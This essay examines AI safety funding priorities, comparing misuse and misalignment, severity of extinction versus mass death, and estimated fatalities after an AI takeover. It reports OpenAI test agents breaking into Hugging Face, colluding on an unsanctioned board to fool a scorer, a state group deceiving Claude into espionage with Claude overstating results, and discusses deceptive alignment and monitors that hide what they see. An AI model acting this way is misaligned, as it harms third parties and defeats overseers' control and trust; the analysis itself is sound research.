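# AI safety research that reduces both misuse harms and misalignment risk

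## Misuse, misalignment and the size of a catastrophe

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Misuse occurs when people use a capable AI system to cause harm, and misalignment occurs when the system itself acts against the intentions of the company that built it. Some research addresses only one of these dangers, but some, such as work on software that monitors an AI system's output for signs of an attack, may help against both. Money and researchers are scarce, and the people who allocate them disagree about the main goal. Some want above all to prevent human extinction, while others want to prevent any disaster that kills a great many people, so a project that looks excellent to one group can look marginal to the other.

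### Who the adversary is

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways AI could do severe damage by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses a model to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The other two categories are mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing it, and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues leave both out of their programme because they expect ordinary safety engineering to make severe mistakes rare, and think structural risks mostly call for new norms and institutions that no developer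 can supply alone.

Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" very broadly. They count a harmful output as misaligned if it has an intrinsic cause that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic cause is something in the system or its training from which one could in principle have predicted the output, even if the system cannot put it into words. If a chatbot jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the joke is a mistake rather than misalignment. A chatbot that praises whatever argument the user favours because human raters rewarded agreement during training is misaligned, although nothing about it is sinister. The most extreme case, and the one that worries Shah and colleagues most, is deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows differs from what people want and deliberately disempowers them to reach it.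 In short, misalignment is an AI system pursuing ends, or taking actions, that it has grounds to know its developers did not intend.

DeepMind's definition of misuse requires that the harm go against the developer's intent. Under this definition, a government that builds a model for use in a massacre, and then uses it for that, has not misused it. The condition is irrelevant to counting harm, because the developer's intent doesn't change how many people die. A simpler definition is that misuse is harm an AI system causes because a person directs it to cause harm.

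The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries. It divides the field differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is close to misuse, but "malfunctions" covers both loss of control over an AI system and ordinary unreliability, which DeepMind separates as misalignment and mistakes. This grouping may suit a policymaker who wants to know what can go wrong with a product, but it is less useful to a research funder because a system that errs and a system that works against its overseers are different problems to solve.

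### Two intrusions

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using its Claude models to run a spying operation. According to the company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002 used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. The targets included technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

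People directed this campaign. They chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen credentials, and which data to take. They deceived Claude by posing as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive testing and by splitting the work into pieces that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one sequence the company describes, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. These figures are all Anthropic's own, and the company sees only what passes through its own models, but its account leaves little doubt that the human operators intended the break-ins.

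Ten months later, in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person telling them to. (An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, running commands and reading the results.) The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The test it used, ExploitGym, gives an agent a vulnerable program and asks for a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in succeeded. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and it meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another. Many of the tasks were extremely hard, and some were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent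 of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count of what followed. METR is a research institute that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert three days later, and the company did not connect the alert to the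 intrusion until 20 July.

The damage was real but limited. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions, roughly two and a half days of activity inside the company's systems, and access to five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested links to ExploitGym or a related test. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards and at least 80 cyber incidents, but no court has yet tested those allegations.

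The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. OpenAI names the search for ready-made solutions as a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answer keys mattered less. On either account, the agents were cheating on a test, and the cheating extended to someone else's computers. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI tools, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their counts probably deserve more confidence than anyone's interpretation of the agents' motives.

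The episode seems to meet the definition of misalignment. OpenAI had instructed these agents to break into software, but not into this software, and the agents noted the difference in their written reasoning. One wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused, before another agent posted a signal to go ahead and a six-minute deadline. OpenAI itself speaks of "dangerous actions that no human directed". The episode also has a slight element of structural risk, because the agents spurred each other on. But Shah and colleagues reserve that class for harms that better alignment or better controls on a single system would not have prevented, and tighter controls on OpenAI's test machines would very likely have prevented this one.

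An engineer who saw only the damaged servers would have struggled to tell the two intrusions apart. In both, AI agents entered strangers' networks, collected credentials and looked through data they had no permission to see. In one case people decided to attack, while in the other the decision arose among the agents.

### The case for dropping the distinction

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. His argument rests on the change from tools to agents. A person misuses a tool by wielding it, but misuses an agent by telling it to do something, after which the agent acts autonomously. From then on, Ngo argued, the process looks much the same as if the agent had started by itself. Only the first step differs, and he doubted that the whole field should be organised around it.

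He then made the point separately for engineering and for policy. In engineering, he paired misalignment problems with similar misuse problems. Developers need to monitor AI behaviour for signs of misalignment and user behaviour for signs of misuse, and they can use many of the same tools for both. Detecting a model that behaves well until some circumstance prompts it to act differently is nearly the same problem as detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model. Secret messages that one AI system sends another to trigger harmful conduct resemble jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get around a model's restrictions.

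On the policy side, Ngo complained that each category lumps together situations with little in common. With biological weapons, releasing powerful models openly looks reckless if the danger is terrorists, but it might even help the defenders if the danger is states, which will have such models anyway. Likewise, a misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is a different problem from one that a major military has deployed throughout its forces. Ngo would sort threats by the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AI systems that tries to seize power illegitimately, and by the coalition's size. Whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge of it would usually not matter.

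Events since the talk support part of this. GTG-1002 closely fits his description of misuse by delegation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in the campaigns Anthropic broke up over the following months, humans were also often overseers rather than hands-on operators. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents those cases as its most notable and novel, and explicitly not as typical misuse.

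Shah and colleagues separate misuse from misalignment because the measures that handle bad human actors differ significantly from those that handle bad AI actors, and this reason still works as a reply to Ngo. A developer can restrict a dangerous model to vetted customers, or ban an account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. Neither measure would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, where the customer was OpenAI. The developer can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, which makes the model part of the defence, but a developer guarding against misalignment has to plan for the model working against that defence. Shah and colleagues therefore treat a misaligned model as an untrusted insider, and they require any argument for its safety to hold even if the AI systems that monitor it are also misaligned and deliberately fail to report what they see. A human attacker outside the company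 doesn't pose this problem as long as the monitors are sound. Even a model with impeccable aims can help a spy who lies to it convincingly, so better aims alone would not have stopped GTG-1002.

None of this refutes Ngo's list of overlaps, and Shah and colleagues grant that many real cases will be mixtures. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to steal its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model and let whoever holds them run and alter it. For such cases they mostly recommend combining the defences against each danger. The overlap is therefore large but incomplete, which gives research funders a reason to keep the terms "misuse" and "misalignment", because they need both to ask whether a project reduces one danger or both.

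### How large is a catastrophe?

No account of either intrusion mentions a death. The debate over research funding is driven by much larger harms, which also need names.

A mass-casualty catastrophe kills very many people but leaves humanity able to recover. A convenient case for calculations is the death of one person in ten, at present about 800 million people. Extinction is the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious way for that to happen, but people might also survive in large numbers under a human or artificial regime that they could never remove. Mass-casualty and existential catastrophes therefore differ in whether humanity can recover, not in how many people die. An existential catastrophe could in principle kill nobody, and a plague that killed most people on Earth would still be a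 mass-casualty catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt.

Published work seldom uses these thresholds. Shah and colleagues aim to prevent "severe harm", meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity, but they deliberately leave the exact threshold open. They place a fatal self-driving car crash below it, because fatal crashes happen regularly anyway, and the permanent destruction of humanity above it. They write that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide where the line falls in between. Numerical thresholds vary widely. One survey of experts uses more than 100 deaths, while a policy paper by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley uses 5 billion or more. The loss of one full airliner would meet the survey's threshold, but an event that killed half of humanity would not meet Shulman and Thornley's. Two reports can therefore both recommend work on "catastrophic" AI risk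 while covering almost none of the same events.

How funders measure harm affects which research they consider worthwhile. Suppose a safeguard makes it much harder for a small group to get an AI system's help with a pathogen that could kill millions of people but not everyone. A funder who counts deaths would value it highly. A funder who cares only about extinction might value it very little and prefer to fund work on systems that could permanently escape human control. The two could split the money between their priorities, but some research might be worth funding for both, either because it reduces both misuse and misalignment risk or because the single danger it reduces matters a great deal by either measure. To be worth funding under every reasonable way of counting these harms, a project must do more good by each funder's measure than the same money would do elsewhere, so having some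 benefit of each kind is not enough. How large the benefits must be depends on how much worse a funder considers extinction than the death of one person in ten.

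## How much worse extinction is than mass death

Two funders who expect a project to prevent the same disasters can still value it very differently because they hold different worldviews, the moral and empirical beliefs that determine how much each outcome matters. Much of this disagreement can be expressed as one number, the severity ratio R, which is how many times worse extinction is than a mass-casualty catastrophe (here, the death of one person in ten) under a given worldview. R doesn't account for how likely each outcome is or which AI risks lead to it.

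### Three worldviews and their ratios

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe kills 800 million people in a world of 8 billion. For simplicity, suppose also that only the number of lives matters, that every life counts equally whenever it is lived, and that the survivors recover fully, so the total loss is 800 million lives.

A funder who counts only people alive today compares 8 billion deaths with 0.8 billion, so R is 10. The funder could instead count years of life lost. The forum post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* takes a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, and concludes "very naively" that extinction would take an average of 32.5 years from each living person. R is still 10 if the smaller catastrophe kills a cross-section of humanity, but it is higher if the victims are mostly old, because they have fewer years to lose.

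Another funder counts future people too, but expects only four more centuries of 10 billion lives each. Extinction then means the loss of 8 + 40 = 48 billion lives, and R is 48/0.8 = 60.

A long future makes the ratio enormous. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people throughout. That comes to 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Dividing those lives by 800 million gives an R of 12.5 million, and including the people alive today barely changes the result.

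| Worldview (illustrative) | Lives lost in extinction | Lives lost if one person in ten dies | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 8 billion | 0.8 billion | 10 |
| Four more centuries | 48 billion | 0.8 billion | 60 |
| Long future | about 10¹⁶ | 0.8 billion | about 10⁷ |

Bostrom regards 10¹⁶ as conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both, he gets 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, which would put R at about 10⁴³. Even with the conservative figure, he calculates that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives.

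In 1984, Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 percent war, but he saw a far greater one between the two wars. If only present people count, Parfit was wrong, since the last 1 percent adds 80 million deaths to nearly 8 billion. If 10¹⁶ future lives also count, losing the last 1 percent is more than a million times as bad as losing the other 99 percent.

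Many people may have no settled view on this. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber. In it, 23 percent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 percent when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77 percent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

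### Why high risk shortens the future worth saving

Bostrom's 10¹⁶ is the number of lives Earth could support over a billion years if nothing went badly wrong. The expected number depends on the risk of extinction in every century of that period. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this creates a problem for people who think the risk is high and whose top priority is reducing it.

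Thorstad starts from a model he credits to Toby Ord, another philosopher. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v and carries the same risk r, and every existential catastrophe is an extinction. The chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next one as well is (1 − r)², and so on. Weighting each century's value by the chance of reaching its end gives the expected value of the future:

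v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 percent, the terms are 0.8v, 0.64v, 0.512v and so on, and they add up to 4v. If r is 0.1 percent, the total is 999v. The four-century worldview, with its R of 60, is therefore less arbitrary than it looks (though the match with 4v is loose, because Thorstad counts the present century among the four). Someone who cares about future people exactly as much as Bostrom does can reach that worldview just by believing that every century brings a one-in-five chance of extinction.

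Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for this century plus an expected v(1 − r)/r for all later ones, which adds up to v/r. The expected gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

So the gain doesn't depend on how dangerous the world is. Halving a 20 percent risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, and halving a 2 percent risk adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50v. Both gains equal half the value of a century. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove, but its future is worth less because every later century carries the same high risk of extinction.

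The gain can never exceed v, which is far less than 10¹⁶ lives but still substantial. If a century holds 10 billion lives, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a billion lives.

Thorstad then loosens the assumptions to see whether a pessimist about risk can recover an astronomical figure. Measuring progress in percentage points favors optimists, because the same reduction in points is worth a hundred times more to someone who puts the risk at 0.2 percent than to someone who puts it at 20 percent. Letting later centuries grow in value raises the pessimist's figure, but it raises the optimist's far more. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from today, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v at a risk of 20 percent and 49,950v at 0.2 percent. Even a project that cut the risk by 10 percent in every future century would be worth only five-ninths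 of a century, given a starting risk of 20 percent and no growth in value. In a blog version of *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad remarks that people who make alarming forecasts to win support for reducing existential risk may have been arguing on behalf of their opponents.

Thorstad (2023) applied this reasoning to Bostrom's figure in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. Surviving for a billion years means getting through ten million centuries in a row. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of doing so at a constant risk, humanity would need that risk to be below about two in a million per century. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, commonly put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. A society facing constant risk would therefore have to become vastly safer to achieve even Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point.

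Low birth rates could also reduce the number of future people, even without a catastrophe. Thorstad cites projections by Geruso and Spears that no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. That would put R between 35 and 48. Thorstad accepts that projections over centuries deserve little confidence, but the assumption that the population will stay near the maximum the planet can support also deserves little.

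### Whether the danger will pass

Someone who thinks extinction risk is high today can expect a vast future only if they also think the risk won't stay high. The time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that risk is high now because technology has outrun humanity's ability to handle it, but will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period.

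Let the perils last N centuries at risk r, after which the risk drops for good to a much lower level s. The safe era is then worth v(1 − s)/s to those who reach it. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

plus a term that is always smaller than v. The product fr is the added chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones. With r at 20 percent and s at 0.1 percent, a 10 percent cut is worth 16v if the perils last two centuries, 2.8v if they last ten and 0.1v if they last fifty. With two perilous centuries and a later risk of one in a million, the same cut would be worth about 16,000v.

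In an analogy from *High risk, low reward*, someone who faces a 20 percent daily chance of death for one weekend, followed by a long and happy life, should spend heavily on surviving it. If the same daily risk lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and might as well enjoy the time. The hypothesis therefore has to hold in a demanding form, in which a short period of danger is followed by deep, permanent safety.

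Thorstad examines several reasons for believing this and finds them unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains in any detail how wisdom would reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. Thorstad tests the idea by considering unity. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people merged with all the others into one actor, it would care for a population twenty times as large, and the importance it gives to survival would rise at most twentyfold.

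Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise, economic argument. In his growth model, richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments, but points out that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists worry about technologies such as AI and synthetic biology. The result also requires societies to allocate resources optimally, but safety benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to leave the spending to others.

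Space settlement would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural existential risk over the next century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for total existential risk. Thorstad thinks an AI system able to take over Earth could probably also deal with a few colonists on Mars.

He mentions in a footnote that advanced AI might itself end the perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk, but he leaves this argument aside as too large for the paper. It is the argument most relevant to AI safety, and it is central to the critical post *Extinction risk and longtermism*, which suggests that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals could neutralise the remaining dangers. The post considers this less than likely, but not wildly unlikely.

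The same critic objects to assuming a constant rate of risk. The Stern Review, a British study of the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. If that rate never changed, humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years, which the critic finds intuitively much too low. Some risks, such as nuclear war, recur for as long as people are exposed to them. Others arise only during a transition, such as the arrival of superintelligent AI. Humanity may never face that risk again if it survives the transition, and there is no such risk if superintelligent AI is impossible.

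The critic infers from this a 5 to 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. A chance of that size greatly increases R. Suppose a funder sees a 90 percent chance that the risk will stay at 20 percent a century and a 10 percent chance that it will fall to one in a million a century after this one. The optimistic possibility contributes about 80,000 expected centuries, and the pessimistic one fewer than four. At 10 billion lives a century, R is about a million.

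To answer this, Thorstad would have to show that lasting safety is close to impossible, and his arguments show only that nobody has explained convincingly how it would come about. But the reply makes R depend almost entirely on the probability of lasting safety, for which there is very little evidence. When a commenter asked why the figure should be 5 percent rather than 0.5 or 50, the post's author answered, "Just my subjective judgement."

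### A case that needs no future generations

Governments may not need to settle how much worse extinction is than mass death before they act. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution, justifies spending far more to prevent catastrophes than governments now do, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

They begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for one from engineered pandemics, and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 percent, which is 1.85 percent per decade if spread evenly. With their threshold of 5 billion deaths and a world population below 9 billion, each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five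 in nine. After a small allowance for people who die of other causes first, the average US citizen has about a 1 percent chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The 17 percent is a rough estimate. It may be too high, because Ord's figure for AI is a probability of existential catastrophe, and AI systems could take permanent control without killing 5 billion people. Shulman and Thornley also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill that many. Their pandemic estimate is too low, as they acknowledge, because it leaves out plagues that kill billions without causing an existential catastrophe.

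Their argument would still hold, however, if their estimates were off by a good deal. They propose measures including vaccine prototypes, a network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the range the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit, $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

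The 0.1-point figure is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley imagine a large set of worlds that match what is known about ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. AI research and governance would account for at most $10 billion of the budget. At their most cautious valuation, that portion would pay for itself if it prevented a global catastrophe in about one world in 65,000.

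A government that cared only about present citizens would therefore fund many of the measures longtermists want. Shulman and Thornley go further and argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral disaster. The most effective measures are worth funding for present citizens alone, and later measures achieve less because earlier ones have removed part of the risk. In their example, there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving either probability reduces the total risk by half a percentage point, and then halving the other reduces it by only a quarter of a point.

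The two policies still differ in places. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 percent, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1 percent, so a funder with a high R would probably move some money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics. The policies differ more over what Shulman and Thornley call pure longtermist goods, which do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is refuges, well-equipped shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge saves few lives, so it looks like a poor purchase at an R of 10 and possibly a superb one at 10⁷. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges according to what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons, which would come to $1.65 billion a year if Americans would give $5 each.

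### When mass death does lasting damage

An R of 10⁷ depends on the assumption that survivors recover fully. Humanity could recover from a mass-casualty catastrophe, but nobody could be certain at the time that it would. Governments might collapse and never return, or the survivors might be less able to withstand the next disaster.

Let F be the number of future lives at stake, and let q be the chance that the death of one person in ten ends up costing humanity its future. The full loss from the catastrophe is then 0.8 billion + qF, and

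R = (8 billion + F) / (0.8 billion + qF)

If only present people count, F is zero and R stays at 10. A q of 1 percent lowers R from 60 to 40 in the four-century worldview and from about 10 million to 100 in the long-future worldview. As F grows, R approaches 1/q but never exceeds it. To keep R near 10 million, one must believe that killing 800 million people has less than one chance in ten million of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, which is a very confident belief about an event with no precedent.

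R would again fall to about 100 if a catastrophe made all later institutions slightly more brutal, and the future 1 percent less valuable as a result. Shulman and Thornley mention that nuclear war could make humanity more vulnerable to other existential catastrophes and could worsen the societies that go on to shape the future. Thorstad reports work by Alexandrie and Eden suggesting that the effect of medium-sized shocks, such as wars and famines, on the number of future lives may be within one or two orders of magnitude of the effect of extinction. R would then be between about 10 and 100 for such shocks.

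Nobody has a good estimate of q, and even its sign is uncertain. A catastrophe might frighten the survivors into building better institutions, which would raise R. Bostrom allows for this when he writes that saving a billion lives almost certainly matters more through its indirect effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", than through the lives themselves. Anyone who values the long future therefore cannot dismiss a mass-casualty catastrophe just because most people survive, since the deaths could still affect that future.

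### Futures that are neither lost nor good

R puts recovery at one end of the scale and extinction at the other. Bostrom also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. His rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, rejects Maxipok even for people who care mainly about the far future. It divides the value of an action into existential impact, which comes from changing the probability that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, and trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if humanity does avoid one. Suppose a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian control that made the future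 5 percent worse for ever. Its existential impact is a gain of 1 percent of the future's value, and its trajectory impact is a loss of 5 percent. Following Maxipok would mean creating this government even though it would do more harm than good.

The rule would be safe if nearly every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best achievable. Bostrom has suggested that good enough civilisations might all converge on the best path over time. But a secure dictator could learn what is right and not care, or avoid learning it. The paper also argues that groups with very different values might divide the resources of space among themselves, which would leave the value of the future as a whole somewhere in the middle.

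Greaves and Tarsney (2023) offer a counterargument in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. Extinction is obviously permanent, so preventing it could clearly affect the far future. Most other attempts to improve that future depend on much more speculative reasoning about very long causal chains. A funder can accept that values and institutions matter enormously and still doubt that anyone knows how to improve them for a thousand years.

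For AI, the intermediate outcomes are hard to ignore. A misaligned system might take permanent control but keep humans alive. If such a future kept a tenth of the value humanity might otherwise achieve, someone with the long-future worldview would consider it nine-tenths as bad as extinction, while a funder who counted only deaths would see no loss. Someone with a different worldview might consider it worse than extinction if the survivors suffered enough. R covers none of these judgements, so a funder who thinks such outcomes are likely needs a separate estimate of how bad they would be.

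## Which AI risks could kill everyone

A funder who thinks extinction is far worse than mass death has a reason to prefer one kind of AI safety research only if misuse and misalignment tend to have different outcomes. A common view is that misalignment threatens extinction, while misuse threatens mass death. Michelle Hutchinson explains the reasoning in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026). An AI system may be so alien that it has far-reaching goals that leave no room for people. Human wrongdoers usually want something that requires other humans to be alive, as a dictator wants subjects. Humanity could also recover from shocks that killed the vast majority of people, so a disaster that wasn't meant to kill everyone would probably leave survivors. A misaligned AI might kill people more deliberately if they were in its way.

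Hutchinson holds this view tentatively. She notes that language models absorb many human concepts in training, and that when their goals differ from ours, those goals are often still easy to understand, such as cheating to finish a task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face two months later had a goal of this kind. Her examples of work aimed specifically at preventing extinction also include preventing AI-enabled biological disasters, which could well begin with misuse.

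### How many people a takeover would kill

Whether misaligned AI would cause human extinction depends on what AI systems would do with people after taking control. The post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI truly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all such life that originated on Earth. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power, with no group of humans controlling them. He largely agrees with the post about indifference. He expects that everyone would die if the AI systems had no motive at all to spare people, probably as a side effect of industrial growth that boiled the oceans or took the planet apart for materials. But he doubts that AI systems would be completely indifferent.

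However, Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. Even a tiny motive might therefore be enough for the AI to spare them. Training might leave it with some concern for humans, or other powerful beings might reward it for sparing them. These could be aliens it meets one day or partners in "acausal trade", in which parties who can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other's behaviour.

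He puts the chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to protect people at 85 percent. He gives a 20 percent chance that this motive fails to protect them because the AI is impatient, competes with other AIs or makes a mistake. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 percent chance that the AI has the motive and that it is enough to protect people. After small adjustments for AIs that care more strongly or don't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 percent chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

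Greenblatt adds a 4 percent chance that the AI causes extinction because it actively wants people dead. The AI might also kill people to win or keep power. If industrial growth has not already caused extinction, he expects killing for power to kill a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Altogether, he puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die on average, so the expected death toll is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about half of humanity.

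These figures depend heavily on whether the AI would care even slightly about humans. One reader who found Greenblatt's reasoning sensible put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 percent, which would make extinction much more likely. Another critic, in the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, argued that even an AI that cared slightly might do nothing for humans. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with humans to one without them, but still prefer an extra galaxy to either.

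Greenblatt replied that he meant a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources, however much that share could provide. He pointed out that most people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. The dispute is over whether training would give a very powerful AI the same restraint, and no one has such a system to examine. Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity to about 35 percent.

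The philosopher William MacAskill reached a similar conclusion in a comment on Hutchinson's post. He thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, the species has a more than 50 percent chance of surviving past 2100, and maybe 80 percent or more. His 80 percent is close to the 75 percent that Greenblatt's figures imply. MacAskill calculates that present civilisation needs only about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so a tiny fraction of AIs could keep some humans alive even if they had only a slight motive to do so. But the species would survive even if billions died and only a few thousand people lived on in a shelter, so his figure is not an estimate of the death toll.

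### Few deaths or nearly all

An average death toll of half of humanity could mean that takeovers typically kill about half of all people, or that some kill almost nobody and others kill everybody. John Clark Levin expects the second pattern. He puts the chance that superintelligent AI causes extinction, or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, at 29 percent. He gives a 63 percent chance of a death toll below 1 percent of the population and an 8 percent chance of anything in between. A commenter on Hutchinson's post also found death rates below 5 percent or above 95 percent more plausible than a rate of 35 percent.

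Levin's best argument is that humans would fight back. Industrial growth could kill billions by accident only if the AI cared enough about people to disempower them without killing them, but not enough to later stop the oceans from boiling. People who saw that coming would resist desperately, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Levin adds that armies, hospitals and power grids limit the damage from an attack until they collapse, after which deaths can rise suddenly.

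His other arguments are weaker. He points out that most airliner accidents kill nobody, while roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. This comparison illustrates his view but adds little evidence for it, because we have no record of superintelligences like the one we have of air crashes. He also expects a rogue AI to be irrational, because present systems often defy people while hallucinating or acting out a malicious persona. The Hugging Face agents are a counterexample, since their aim was understandable and they pursued it with some skill.

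Levin says his estimates imply that a takeover would kill 89 percent of people on average. He seems to include only disasters that kill more than 1 percent of humanity in that figure. If the intermediate cases kill half of humanity on average, the calculation is (29 + 4)/37, which is 89 percent. A takeover that killed almost nobody would fall into his 63 percent group, and including such takeovers would lower the average. Some of the gap between his estimate and Greenblatt's may therefore come from what each counts as a takeover.

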